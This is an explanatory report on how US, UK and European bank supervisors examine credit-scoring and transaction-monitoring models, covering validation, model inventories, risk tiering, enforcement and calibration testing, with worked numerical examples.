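# What Bank Supervisors Learned from Examining Machine Learning Models, and What It Means for Government Evaluation of Frontier AI

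## Why bank supervisors examine models, and what an examination involves

Banks use statistical models for decisions that staff once made case by case, such as whether to lend to an applicant or which payments to investigate as possible money laundering. In bank supervision, a model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. Supervisors are the public agencies that oversee banks, and examiners are their staff who inspect them. Examiners have looked at models for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a guidance bulletin on examining credit scoring models in 1997 and still listed it in its 2021 handbook for examiners, *Model Risk Management*. Governments opened the first institutes for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, only in 2023.

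Governments supervise banks as well as regulating them because nobody can directly measure how likely a bank is to fail. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, compares banks with factories. An environmental agency can measure a factory's emissions and tell whether they exceed the limit. Bank regulators can't measure a 1% chance of failure, so they write rules about things they can observe, chiefly how much equity capital and ready cash a bank must hold. These measures miss some risks. For example, a bank's accounts show what share of its assets consists of commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank made them. Supervisors can also see the bank's internal records. Tarullo thinks their distinctive job is to spot activity that gets around the rules' limits on risk, whether or not the bank intends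 it.

Models fit that description well. A bank can meet every capital requirement while its credit model underestimates defaults. Worse, some banks use models to estimate their credit losses and the capital they need, so a modelling error can distort the figures that the rules rely on.

### What a credit model and a transaction monitoring model do

Suppose a woman asks a bank for $8,000 to buy a car. A credit model estimates the probability that she will default, say within two years. The traditional version is a scorecard. Its developers take records of past loans, pick a few characteristics that went together with default, and fit one weight to each, often by logistic regression. A toy example:

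$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -4.0 + 0.8\,m + 1.5\,u$$

Here $p$ is the probability of default, $m$ is the number of payments she missed in the past year, and $u$ is the fraction of her credit card limit that she is using. (Real scorecards have more characteristics, and lenders usually convert the weights into whole-number points.) With one missed payment and 60% of her limit in use, $z$ is −2.3 and $p$ is about 9%. If the bank lends only when $p$ is below 6%, it turns her down. Without the missed payment, $p$ would be about 4% and she would get the loan, so anyone with the formula can see that the missed payment is why she was refused.

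A machine learning version starts from the same past loans, but the developers do not fix the shape of the formula in advance. One common method builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their results. A missed payment might then count heavily for someone near her card limit and hardly at all for someone with twenty years of on-time payments. This flexibility can make predictions more accurate, but a missed payment no longer has a single weight, so the bank needs another method to work out why the estimate for this applicant was 9%. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied AI in finance in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It reports that US banking agencies have said poor explainability can make it harder for a bank to judge whether a model is sound, for independent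 reviewers to check it, and for the bank to comply with the law. GAO also notes that some regression techniques banks have used for decades could arguably count as AI.

Transaction monitoring is the automated screening of payments for signs of money laundering. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and people who want to avoid a report sometimes keep each deposit just under that amount. A bank might therefore write a fixed rule that raises an alert when a customer makes several cash deposits below $10,000 that total more than $10,000 within five days. If a restaurant owner deposits $9,500, $9,200 and $9,800 in cash on successive days, the system raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to dismiss it or file a Suspicious Activity Report with the authorities.

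A machine learning version compares the deposits with the account's history and with similar customers' deposits, then scores how unusual they are. The restaurant owner might score low because the business takes in that much cash every summer. A student's account that receives forty small transfers and sends the whole sum abroad the same evening might score high, even though the bank never wrote a rule about students. Banks have a strong incentive to try this because the vast majority of money laundering alerts are false alarms, according to International Monetary Fund work cited by GAO.

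### Who examines whom

According to GAO, the United States divides the work among its agencies by type of institution and type of law. British and European supervisors divide it differently.

| Supervisor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (US) | Companies that own banks, and state-chartered banks that join the Federal Reserve System |
| OCC (US) | National banks, federal savings associations, and federal branches of foreign banks |
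| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, FDIC (US) | State-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System; it also insures deposits at all insured banks |
| National Credit Union Administration, NCUA (US) | Federally chartered credit unions |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, CFPB (US) | Compliance with consumer finance law at institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, and at some non-bank lenders |
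| Prudential Regulation Authority, PRA (UK) | The financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms |
| Financial Conduct Authority, FCA (UK) | How financial firms treat customers, and their controls against money laundering |
| European Central Bank, ECB | The soundness of the euro area's largest banks, including the models they use to calculate capital |
| De Nederlandsche Bank, DNB (Netherlands) | The soundness of smaller Dutch banks, and money laundering controls at Dutch banks generally |

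An American banking group can therefore be supervised by the Federal Reserve at its parent company, the OCC at its national bank, and the CFPB on consumer lending. All three may be interested in the same credit model for different reasons. The OCC, for example, worries about loan losses, while the CFPB wants to know whether the bank gave an applicant the true reasons for a refusal.

### The 2011 guidance

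For fifteen years American examiners judged models largely by the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Most people in banking call it SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Supervisory guidance is a published statement of what a supervisor considers sound practice. It is not binding law, though Tarullo observes that banks usually change their practices in response to supervisors. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC rescinded SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, when they issued SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

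The agencies defined model risk in 2011 as the potential for harm when a bank bases its decisions on model results that are "incorrect or misused". A scorecard can be incorrect because of an error such as a wrong weight or a corrupted data feed. It can also be sound for the salaried borrowers whose loans the developers studied, but be misused when the bank applies it to the self-employed. The agencies said the risk rises with the model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs, how widely the bank uses it, and how much depends on it. They also told banks to consider models together, because several models that share one data source can all fail at once.

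The agencies left banks some discretion over what counts as a model. The definition required quantitative estimates, so a fixed alert rule like the one in the restaurant example would often fall outside it. The OCC told examiners in its 2021 handbook that each bank decides whether a tool is a model, but that either way the bank should match its controls to the risk of how the tool is used.

SR 11-7 covers model development and use, validation, and governance. On development, the agencies asked for a written statement of the model's purpose, data that resemble the bank's customers, and tests that include extreme inputs. They saw a model's users as a helpful check on it, but noted that users rarely question errors that benefit them. For example, loan officers whose bonuses depend on volume will complain when a scorecard rejects good customers but probably won't when it approves bad ones.

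Validation is a review of whether the model works as intended and where its limits lie, by people independent enough to criticise it. The agencies wanted it done before first use, with a further review at least once a year. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until it had fixed them. SR 11-7 gives validation three elements, and the car loan shows what each involves:

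- *Evaluation of conceptual soundness* covers the design. Validators read the documentation, question the choice of variables, and shift the inputs slightly to see what happens. If raising card use from 60% to 61% moved the estimate from 9% to 15%, the model would be unstable.
- *Ongoing monitoring* covers the model in service. Staff check that the data still arrive intact and that nobody has altered the code without approval, and they compare the estimates with those of another model. They also study overrides, the cases where a loan officer overrules the model. If the officers' decisions regularly turn out better, the model needs work.
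- *Outcomes analysis* compares the estimates with what later happened. Take 1,000 borrowers whom the model put at 4%. About 40 should default, and if the defaults are independent of one another, chance alone would rarely push the number outside the range of 28 to 52. Seventy defaults would call for an explanation.

For the last of these, the comparison, which the agencies called back-testing, has to use a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Testing on a held-out part of the original data is good practice but no substitute, presumably because those loans were exposed to the same economic conditions as the rest. A two-year default estimate takes two years to check, so the agencies asked banks to watch early signs in the meantime and still do the full test later.

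The remaining part is governance, which concerns who has the authority to do what. The board and senior managers set policy, the bank keeps a model inventory (a record of the models it has in use or under development), and control staff can restrict a model's use. Internal audit checks whether all of this happens in practice, without repeating the validators' work.

All three parts involve what the agencies called effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A validator lacks expertise if they can't follow the mathematics, independence if their bonus depends on the launch date, and standing if the head of lending ignores their memos. Separate reporting lines help with independence, but the agencies said banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. As evidence of standing, they suggested a track record of models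 the bank had changed because of validation, which is harder to produce than an organisation chart.

### From the request letter to the consent order

Examiners decide whether to look at a particular model when they plan an examination. Officials at the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the NCUA told GAO that they typically review AI as part of broader examinations of safety and soundness, information technology or legal compliance, if they identified it as relevant during planning.

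The OCC sets out the steps of an examination in its *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), another handbook for its staff. The examiner in charge sends the bank a request letter, reads the response, assigns the team, and writes a scope memo that tells each member what to cover. Under the 2021 handbook, examiners of models start with earlier work papers, audit reports, the bank's list of unresolved model problems and the minutes of its committees. They ask managers what has changed since the last visit, including data, staff, suppliers and economic conditions. If the models look difficult, they can discuss bringing in the OCC's Risk Analysis Division. The team then meets with the bank's managers to explain the scope and settle who will answer questions.

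Most of the work that follows is reviewing the bank's own checks. The OCC directs examiners to determine whether managers have verified the model's inputs and compared the model with a benchmark, and to evaluate what they did with the back-testing results. Examiners choose the procedures that suit the bank and rarely use the whole list. If they still doubt the bank's controls, they can do deeper verification, but the OCC tells them not to do work that is the bank's responsibility.

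So an examiner looking at the car loan model would probably ask for the latest validation report rather than refit the formula. She would check who wrote the report and whom they answer to, then trace one of its findings to see whether the bank acted on it. If the validators had reported the 70 defaults and the lending department had kept using the same scorecard for another year, she would criticize the bank's response at least as much as the mathematics.

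Examiners rate the overall quantity of risk from the bank's models as low, moderate or high, and the quality of the bank's management of that risk as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak. At an exit meeting, the examiner in charge presents preliminary findings and asks managers to commit to corrections. A supervisory letter follows. The board receives a report on the whole bank once in each supervisory cycle, with ratings from 1 (best) to 5. Tarullo notes that a poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and require it to seek approval for new directors and senior managers, so a finding about models can affect the whole bank if it feeds into the rating.

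Supervisors did not always have graduated responses. Under the National Banking Act of the 1860s, the OCC could advise a bank, and if the bank ignored the advice and had also broken the statute, it could close the bank. There was little in between. Congress gave the agencies power to issue cease-and-desist orders in 1966, and in 1978 it added money penalties. The present ladder has these rungs:

1. A supervisory observation, which is a suggestion that the bank may decline.
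2. A matter requiring attention (MRA), a non-public finding that a supervisor tells the bank to correct. The Federal Reserve has a more urgent variant, the matter requiring immediate attention.
3. An informal enforcement action, in effect a private written commitment by the bank's board.
4. A formal enforcement action, most often a consent order: a public, legally binding order that the bank accepts, usually without admitting the findings.

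Supervisors can impose money penalties along with an order or separately. The OCC typically begins by issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA) or citing a legal violation, and takes stronger action when a fault is severe or the bank has not corrected it.

### What the public can and cannot see

Almost everything below the fourth rung is secret. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, part of its regular public report on supervision, confirms that ratings are confidential and that supervisors communicate MRAs in confidence to a bank's managers and board. British and EU law impose similar secrecy on their supervisors. The usual defence is that news of a bad rating could start a run on the bank, and that bankers speak more openly to examiners who keep what they hear confidential. Both reasons seem sound, but the secrecy leaves outsiders with little means of judging the examiners.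 Tarullo argues that supervision is opaque in the same way as the banks, which makes it hard for Congress and the public to hold the agencies to account, and for agency heads to monitor their own line staff. Until August 2026 the OCC did not publish even its internal manual on MRAs, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

The information that remains public consists of aggregate counts, summaries of horizontal reviews, enforcement orders, and audits of the supervisors, and each gives a distorted picture in a different way.

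At the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had 121 findings outstanding at the eight largest US banking groups, about 15 for each. It had 1,007 at some 3,300 community banking organisations, or roughly one for every three. These counts don't show how many findings concern models, because the Federal Reserve sorts them into broad categories such as IT and operational risk, or risk management and internal controls, and a finding about a faulty credit model could plausibly fall into either. GAO's count is more specific: between fiscal year 2020 and its report in May 2025, the OCC issued 17 MRAs related to AI. That count can't be converted into a rate without knowing how many AI models OCC examiners looked at in those years, so it could mean that banks manage AI well or that examiners rarely looked.

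The number of findings also changes when policy changes. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing all its outstanding safety-and-soundness findings, and it has closed some and downgraded others to observations because they did not meet its new standard. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that limits MRAs to actual breaches of banking law and to imprudent practices that have materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or threaten a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explicitly describes this as a narrowing away from concerns about policies, process and documentation, which are the concerns that a review of model validation tends to produce. A fall in findings about models after 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the models had improved.

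A horizontal review examines the same subject at several banks at once so that supervisors can compare them. These reviews are the best source on ordinary practice because examiners choose the banks before they know what they will find. But the results go to the participating banks in confidence, and the public sees a summary only when a supervisor decides to publish one or an auditor asks. GAO reported, for instance, that the OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023 and made observations and recommendations but issued no matters requiring attention (MRAs). Findings from large banks, which can afford specialist validators, are weak evidence about a regional lender that buys its scorecard from a supplier.

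Most of what people outside banking know about these examinations comes from enforcement orders, because the orders name the bank and describe the fault. They are also the least representative source. They cover severe cases, repeated faults and banks that were slow to respond, in wording that lawyers have often negotiated. A bank that fixes its model promptly after an MRA never appears in one. The orders probably lean towards money laundering as well, because US law requires the agencies to issue a cease-and-desist order when a bank fails to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme, but not when it builds a credit model badly.

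Audits, by contrast, focus on how the supervisors performed. GAO and the agencies' inspectors general write them and can read the confidential files. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) covers how long staff took to confirm that large banks had corrected their faults, using a sample of real findings. Such audits provide good evidence on delays but little on the models themselves.

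The most serious gap in the public record may be that it leaves out successes. When a validator stops a bad scorecard before launch, no customer loses a loan because of it, no examiner writes a finding, and the public never hears about it. The record can show in some detail how model controls fail at particular banks, but it gives almost no basis for estimating how often they work.

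## Finding every model a bank uses and ranking the risk

An examiner can ask for a model's validation report only if she knows the model exists, so she starts with the bank's model inventory. She judges whether the list is complete and whether the bank has put each model in the right risk tier, which determines how closely the bank checks it. A bank with hundreds of models can't study them all in depth, so most get only the checks that the lower tiers require.

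### What counts as a model

SR 11-7 limited the term "model" to methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and produce quantitative estimates. The car loan scorecard plainly qualifies, and a fixed alert rule usually doesn't. Other tools that affect customers are harder to classify. For example, a website tool that picks which credit card to show a visitor produces the name of a card rather than a number, although it probably scores every card before choosing.

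British supervisors chose a broader definition of a model. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) includes quantitative methods with qualitative outputs, such as systems that recommend products to customers. When several respondents to the draft pointed out that this went further than SR 11-7, the PRA replied that models had become more complex since 2011 and that other regulators had also broadened their definitions. It also asked banks to consider applying some model controls to complex rule-based systems that materially affect decisions, such as anti-money-laundering systems. A British bank might therefore apply model controls to a large alert system made up entirely of fixed rules. American agencies have narrowed their definition, and SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic, rule-based software and generative AI.

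The NCUA, which supervises credit unions, had the narrowest American guidance on model risk. GAO found that this guidance, last updated in 2016, covered only models of interest rate risk. The agency told GAO that interest rate risk models were historically the most common, but acknowledged that credit unions increasingly use models to underwrite loans, run stress tests and detect fraud. GAO recommended guidance that covers more kinds of model, and the NCUA generally agreed.

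Despite the gap, the agency sent a letter to one credit union about an AI-driven program that approved loans instantly without steps such as verifying income, and criticised the credit union's governance, reporting and risk mitigation. Supervisors can therefore act on a tool that their model guidance doesn't mention, but someone has to notice it first.

### Building the list

SR 11-7 asked banks to include recently retired models in the inventory. Retired models still matter because the loans they approved can stay on the books for years. SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC, describes an effective inventory as one with enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. For the car loan scorecard, that would presumably include its owner, the products it covers, its data sources, its known limits, the date of its last validation and its tier.

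A model can be left off these lists when an analyst writes a forecasting script that a whole department comes to rely on, or when a supplier adds a risk score to software the bank already uses. Some firms sell tools for finding such models. CIMCON's *What is SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management?* advertises regular scans for possible models in spreadsheets, Python and R programs, and other companies' software.

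AI seems to have made it harder for banks to find and rank their models. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together senior model risk staff from ten banks and building societies in October, and reported that early AI experiments had exposed gaps in how these institutions classified, listed, monitored and validated their models. Another consultancy, KPMG, found that many British banks still had work to do on identifying, documenting and ranking their rule-based methods, and that their plans to fix this typically run for two to three years. Both consultancies sell help with these problems, so they have some reason to describe them as widespread.

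The PRA's evidence supports the same conclusion. Its principles took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models, and the PRA (2023) expected those banks to assess themselves against the principles at least once a year. In 2025 it reviewed how firms govern AI and machine learning models, and in October its staff presented the findings to 21 firms. The slides for the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) report inaccurate or missing information in inventories, which left firms with an incomplete view of their total model risk. The slides don't give the number of firms reviewed or the share with faulty inventories, so the problem could be common or confined to a few.

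In 2016 the ECB began a review of the models that large euro area banks use to calculate capital. Its *Status update on TRIM* (2018) gives interim results on how banks manage model risk, but no count of missing inventories or wrong tiers. Of the 55 banks that received follow-up letters, 27% had no model risk management in the sense of steering and reducing the risk, 31% had some practices but had not formalised or documented them, and 13% did not recognise model risk as a material risk. A bank that doesn't regard model risk as material has little reason to keep a careful list of its models. These figures are also about models that banks need a supervisor's permission to use. Banks probably paid no more attention to their marketing or fraud models.

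An examiner can find models missing from a bank's inventory by starting from the bank's decisions. Wherever the bank accepts, refuses, prices or flags a customer, she can identify what produces that result and check whether it is in the inventory. She can also check the inventory against the bank's contracts with software suppliers.

### Ranking the models

SR 26-2 lists the factors that go into a model's risk tier and lets each bank decide how to combine them. A model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much depends on the model's output, which a bank can measure by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio. On purpose, the agencies generally treat models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk as riskier than others. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, which is higher for models that are more complex, rest on more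 assumptions or use weaker data.

A simple five-variable scorecard for a $3 billion mortgage portfolio would therefore rank high, while a complex neural network that sorts incoming post might rank low. Models between these two are harder to rank, and the result depends on how the bank weighs complexity against the money at stake.

Seven respondents to the PRA's 2022 draft thought its principle on tiering was too prescriptive, mainly because it listed so many factors for assessing complexity. The PRA still expected every bank to assess complexity in some way, but let banks choose the factors. By 2025 its staff were describing explainability as a key factor, which tends to move machine learning models up the ranking.

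The PRA review found that some banks did not follow their own rules for ranking models. For example, a bank's policy might say that every AI model has at least medium complexity, while its inventory lists AI models as low. An examiner can find this mismatch in minutes by filtering a spreadsheet. It suggests that nobody at the bank had compared the two documents, and it raises doubts about the entries that are harder to verify.

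The same staff also warned that a bank might use one technique for credit cards in five countries and rate each copy as low risk because each portfolio is small. A fault in the technique would then affect all five at once, so the bank should also rank the copies as a group.

### The OCC's review of seven large banks

The most detailed public account of how banks rank machine learning models by risk comes from the OCC's 2019–2023 review of seven large banks, which ended without any matters requiring attention (MRAs). According to GAO, many of the banks had satisfactory risk management practices for their AI and machine learning models. The weaknesses were in how the banks ranked the models and in the evidence they could provide about bias.

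Some of the banks' risk assessments did not explicitly account for the risks and complexities particular to AI. Some banks classified AI and machine learning models as low risk, so they might evaluate those models less often and govern them less strictly. GAO notes in a footnote that the banks had given reasons for the lower ratings. The OCC still recommended that they review their tiering methods and also consider reputational, compliance, operational and other risks.

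The OCC's advice suggests that the banks' criteria for ranking models were too narrow, probably because they gave most weight to direct financial loss. The OCC did not report that the banks had ranked models carelessly or that the ratings were wrong by the banks' own criteria. For example, a ranking based on financial loss would put a chatbot that answers questions about overdraft fees at the bottom, because no loan depends on it. But if the chatbot regularly misstates the fees, the bank could be misleading thousands of customers in breach of consumer law.

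All seven banks gave the OCC only limited information on their efforts to evaluate bias and fair lending problems in AI, though they may have done more testing than they showed. The two weaknesses could be linked. If a bank ignores compliance risk when it assigns a model's tier, a low tier gives staff no reason to order a bias test. The OCC said it planned to keep assessing how banks manage potential bias.

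The absence of MRAs is hard to interpret. At the time, the OCC could issue one for a practice that departed from sound risk management and had the potential to harm the bank's condition, a lower standard than the one in the rule it adopted in 2026. Its examiners evidently either thought these weaknesses did not meet even that standard or preferred to give advice while banks and supervisors were still learning. The OCC's 17 AI-related MRAs must have come from other examinations. GAO does not specify how many of the seven banks it means by "some", which could be two or five. Much of the review also predates the spread of generative AI, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

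The guidance now gives less support to the OCC's advice on tiering. SR 26-2 describes model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A fine for breaking consumer law is a financial consequence, so a bank can still count compliance when it ranks its models. But the 2026 text gives more support than the 2011 text to ranking them by credit losses alone.

### A card model that outgrows its tier

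A tier that is correct when the bank assigns it can also be wrong a year later. Suppose a bank receives a million credit card applications a year and approves about 60% of them, with an average credit limit of $5,000. The card department launches a machine learning approval model on a random 1% of applications and keeps the old scorecard for the rest. The model will grant about $30 million of credit lines a year. The bank's policy puts lending models below $100 million a year in the low tier, so the low rating is correct.

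At this bank, a low-tier model gets a short review of its documents before launch, a yearly performance report that the card department itself writes, and a full validation after three years. A high-tier model gets independent validation before launch, monthly monitoring, a new validation every year, and approval by a committee of senior managers.

The model approves more applicants and early defaults look fine, so the card department raises the model's share every three months, to 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 40%. After eighteen months the model is granting $1.2 billion of credit a year. Nobody has changed the code, and the inventory still lists it as low risk.

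The rise in risk is easy to calculate. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues work on engineering models, such as a classifier that looks for defects in X-rays of welds. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, define model risk as the expected impact of a model's outputs, and note that even an unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development cost if nobody uses what it produces. In a simplified form of their equation, the risk per applicant is

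$$R = \sum_{s}\sum_{o} \Pr(s)\,\Pr(o \mid s)\,I(s,o)$$

where $s$ is the truth about the applicant (will default or won't), $o$ is the model's output (approve or refuse), and $I$ is the cost of that combination. Suppose 20% of applicants would default, and the model wrongly approves a fifth of them at a cost of $4,000 each. It also wrongly refuses 30% of the good applicants, each of whom would have earned the bank $200. Counting only these mistakes, $R$ is 0.2 × 0.2 × $4,000 + 0.8 × 0.3 × $200, or $208 per applicant. At 1% of applications, that comes to about $2 million a year. At 40%, it is $83 million, from exactly the same model.

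This assumes that the model's error rates stay constant as it handles more applications. They might not, and the model has not been through the checks that would detect a change. No independent validator has compared its approvals with the old scorecard's, and no senior committee has asked why a pilot now handles two applications in five. The bank monitors the model once a year, although the PRA has suggested that even six-month intervals may be too long for models that recalibrate themselves. An examiner who picks models from the top of the inventory would probably skip this one too.

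Whether the bank catches the problem depends on what its policy uses to trigger a new rating:

| Rule for rating a model again | When it catches the card model | Credit lines granted by then |
|---|---|---|
| When someone changes the code | Never | No limit |
| When a single step adds more than 20 percentage points to its share | Never, since the largest step was 15 | No limit |
| At the three-year validation | Month 36, at a 40% share | $2.2 billion |
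| Once a year, for every model | Month 12, at the move to 15% | $135 million |
| When annual credit lines would pass $100 million | Month 6, at the move to 5% | $23 million |

The three-year validation also comes too late in another way. If the model predicts default within two years, only accounts from the first year are old enough for a full test at month 36, and they make up 6% of the credit granted using the model.

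The last rule in the table is a numerical version of a sentence in SR 26-2. The agencies say that a bank may do little more than identify immaterial models and monitor their performance and the "conditions under which the use of those models may become material". For the card model, the bank could write that condition into the inventory when it assigns the tier: low risk while annual credit lines stay below $100 million. The credit line total should come from the lending system rather than the card department, which has an interest in keeping the model in the low tier. Ideally, the software that routes applications would also stop at the limit until model risk staff had assigned a new tier.

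The second rule fails because it looks at each step separately. The PRA has warned about the same problem with changes to models themselves, where a series of immaterial recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The remedy is to measure change from the model's last independent assessment. Banks' existing arrangements may not do this reliably. Of 21 euro area banks that received formal ECB decisions in the early stage of its review, 29% had no policy on model changes or had failed to notify their supervisor of material ones. If banks miss changes to a model, they can easily miss changes in how much they use it.

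An examiner can check a model's risk tier with one request. She asks for the model's monthly share of applications since launch and compares it with the exposure figure the bank used to set the tier.

### The paperwork objection

Banks object that a broad definition of a model makes their staff spend too much time on trivial tools. Several respondents to the PRA's 2022 draft principles said a broad reading could bring in calculation methods that banks do not normally treat as models. The consultancy Treliant suggested that the number of models might be the greatest burden of the new British rules, because model risk teams had traditionally managed a small set of models they could interpret. The complaint has grown with AI. The Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, where firms warned that current methods of managing model risk may not be sustainable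 as AI spreads, according to the trade publication QA Financial.

Skilled validators are scarce, and reviewing a spreadsheet that forecasts canteen demand leaves them less time for the mortgage model. Long lists can also make people careless, which may partly explain why some inventories contain errors.

The strength of the objection depends on what a bank must do for each tool it lists. A bank might have 400 models under a narrow definition and 4,000 tools under a broad one. If each entry takes an hour a year to write and update, the 3,600 extra tools need about two full-time staff. If each tool also needs a 240-hour validation every year, they need about 480. Supervisors have not asked for that second level of work, which would be absurd. The San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) made clear that SR 11-7 was already meant to apply according to each bank's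 size, complexity and use of models, and SR 26-2 lets a bank do very little with immaterial models once it has identified them.

Most of the extra cost would come from validating some of the tools the bank finds. If 5% of the additional tools needed a full validation, the bank would have to do 180 more validations and would need about 24 more staff. Banks may reasonably object to this cost, but under a narrow definition they would be using those 180 tools without a full validation.

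## Testing whether a credit model is sound and accurate

When a bank puts a credit model in a high tier, its validators have to test the model in depth, and an examiner judges whether they did so properly. Validators usually start by reviewing the design and the data. They then test the model on loans the developers did not use and compare it with a simpler model. For as long as the bank uses the model, they keep comparing its estimates with actual defaults.

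The car loan scorecard, with its two variables and its 6% cut-off, can serve as the example throughout.

### The design and the data

To judge conceptual soundness, validators first check that the model estimates what the bank needs. For example, one department may count a borrower as in default after 30 days without payment and another after 90. An estimate of default risk over one year is also too low for a decision that depends on the risk over two. Validators then ask whether there is a sensible reason to include each variable in the formula and whether its weight has the right sign.

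A negative weight on missed payments, for example, would mean the model rates people who miss payments as safer borrowers. Past lending decisions can produce such a weight. If loan officers used to approve people with missed payments only when they had large savings, the bank's records would show those borrowers defaulting less than average. A validator who knew how the officers worked would ask the developers to add savings to the model.

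The records also don't show how refused applicants would have repaid. A model can look accurate on the bank's own loans and be badly wrong about the people the bank used to refuse, which matters once the bank starts approving them. To find out, some lenders approve a small random sample of applicants who miss the cut-off. They lose money on some of these loans, but the information is hard to get any other way.

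Checks on data quality may well find more faults than a review of the mathematics. Validators trace a sample of loans back to the original records, look for duplicates and gaps, and ask why the developers excluded certain loans. Suppose the software stores a blank card-use field as zero. If that field is blank for an applicant who has missed one payment and is using 60% of her limit, her estimated chance of default drops from 9% to 4%, and the bank approves her. A review of the mathematics alone would miss this fault because the formula is correct.

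### Ranking loans the developers did not use

A model nearly always does well on the loans its developers used to fit it, so validators want two further tests. An out-of-sample test uses loans that the developers set aside from the same period. An out-of-time test uses loans from a later period, when the economy, the bank's marketing and its customers may all have changed.

The usual score for both is the AUC, short for area under the (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It measures only ranking. Take one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, both at random: the AUC is the probability that the model gave the defaulter the higher estimate. With $n_D$ defaulters and $n_R$ repayers,

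$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_D\,n_R}\sum_{i=1}^{n_D}\sum_{j=1}^{n_R}\left[\mathbf{1}(p_i>p_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(p_i=p_j)\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the estimate for a defaulter, $p_j$ is the estimate for a repayer, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the defaulters had estimates of 9% and 4%, and the repayers 6%, 3% and 2%. That makes six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly and gets one wrong (4% against 6%), so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

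The out-of-time result can be much worse, and how much worse depends on the type of model. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) tested fraud models on a public set of 590,540 transactions. On later data, the AUC of a neural network fell from 0.9205 to 0.8579, while that of a model made of many small decision trees fell by only 0.0017. This is one dataset, and a credit model would probably decay more slowly, because fraudsters deliberately change their methods and car buyers don't. But a bank that compared the two models only on data from the same period would not have seen this difference coming.

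### Comparison with a simpler model

Validators also need something to compare a model's AUC with. An AUC of 0.73 may be excellent for one product and poor for another, because borrowers who will default are harder to identify in some groups than in others. The standard approach is to fit a second model, called a challenger or benchmark, to the same loans.

Suppose a bank wants to replace its scorecard, which has an out-of-time AUC of 0.72, with a tree model that scores 0.73. If the bank approved the same number of loans with either, the tree model might let through 570 future defaulters instead of 600. At $4,000 per default, that would save $120,000. The bank has to weigh this saving against the cost of validating, monitoring and explaining a more complicated model, and for a portfolio this small it could reasonably keep the scorecard. For a portfolio a hundred times larger, the same 0.01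 gain in AUC would save $12 million.

The comparison is also useful when the bank uses the simple model. If a tree model beats the scorecard by a wide margin, the scorecard is probably missing something, such as a variable that matters only for certain borrowers. The developers may be able to add that variable and keep the formula readable.

### Comparing the estimates with what happened

Outcomes analysis begins once the bank has lent the money. Suppose the bank sorts borrowers into five bands by estimated risk, and each band held 20% of borrowers when the scorecard was developed. The bank then makes 20,000 more loans. The scorecard predicts 400 defaults (2%), but 600 borrowers (3%) default.

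| Band | Share at development | Share of later loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 20% | 30% | 36 of 6,000 (0.6%) | 54 (0.9%) |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 60 of 5,000 (1.2%) | 90 (1.8%) |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 120 (3.0%) |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 144 (4.8%) |
| 5 (riskiest) | 20% | 10% | 128 of 2,000 (6.4%) | 192 (9.6%) |

The ranking has held. Each band still defaults more often than the one before it, and the AUC across the bands is 0.72, against 0.71 at development. (With 600 defaults the standard error of the AUC is about 0.012, so the change means nothing.)

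Calibration, which is the match between predicted and actual default rates, has failed badly. If defaults are independent of one another, the gap in standard errors is

$$\frac{d-\bar p}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}} = \frac{0.03-0.02}{\sqrt{0.02\times 0.98/20{,}000}} \approx \frac{0.01}{0.00099} \approx 10$$

where $d$ is the actual default rate, $\bar p$ the average estimate and $n$ the number of loans. Chance would essentially never produce ten standard errors. Because AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, a bank could multiply every estimate by ten and the AUC would stay the same. A monitoring report that gives the AUC alone would therefore show this scorecard in perfect health while the bank took 200 unexpected defaults, which at $4,000 each cost it $800,000.

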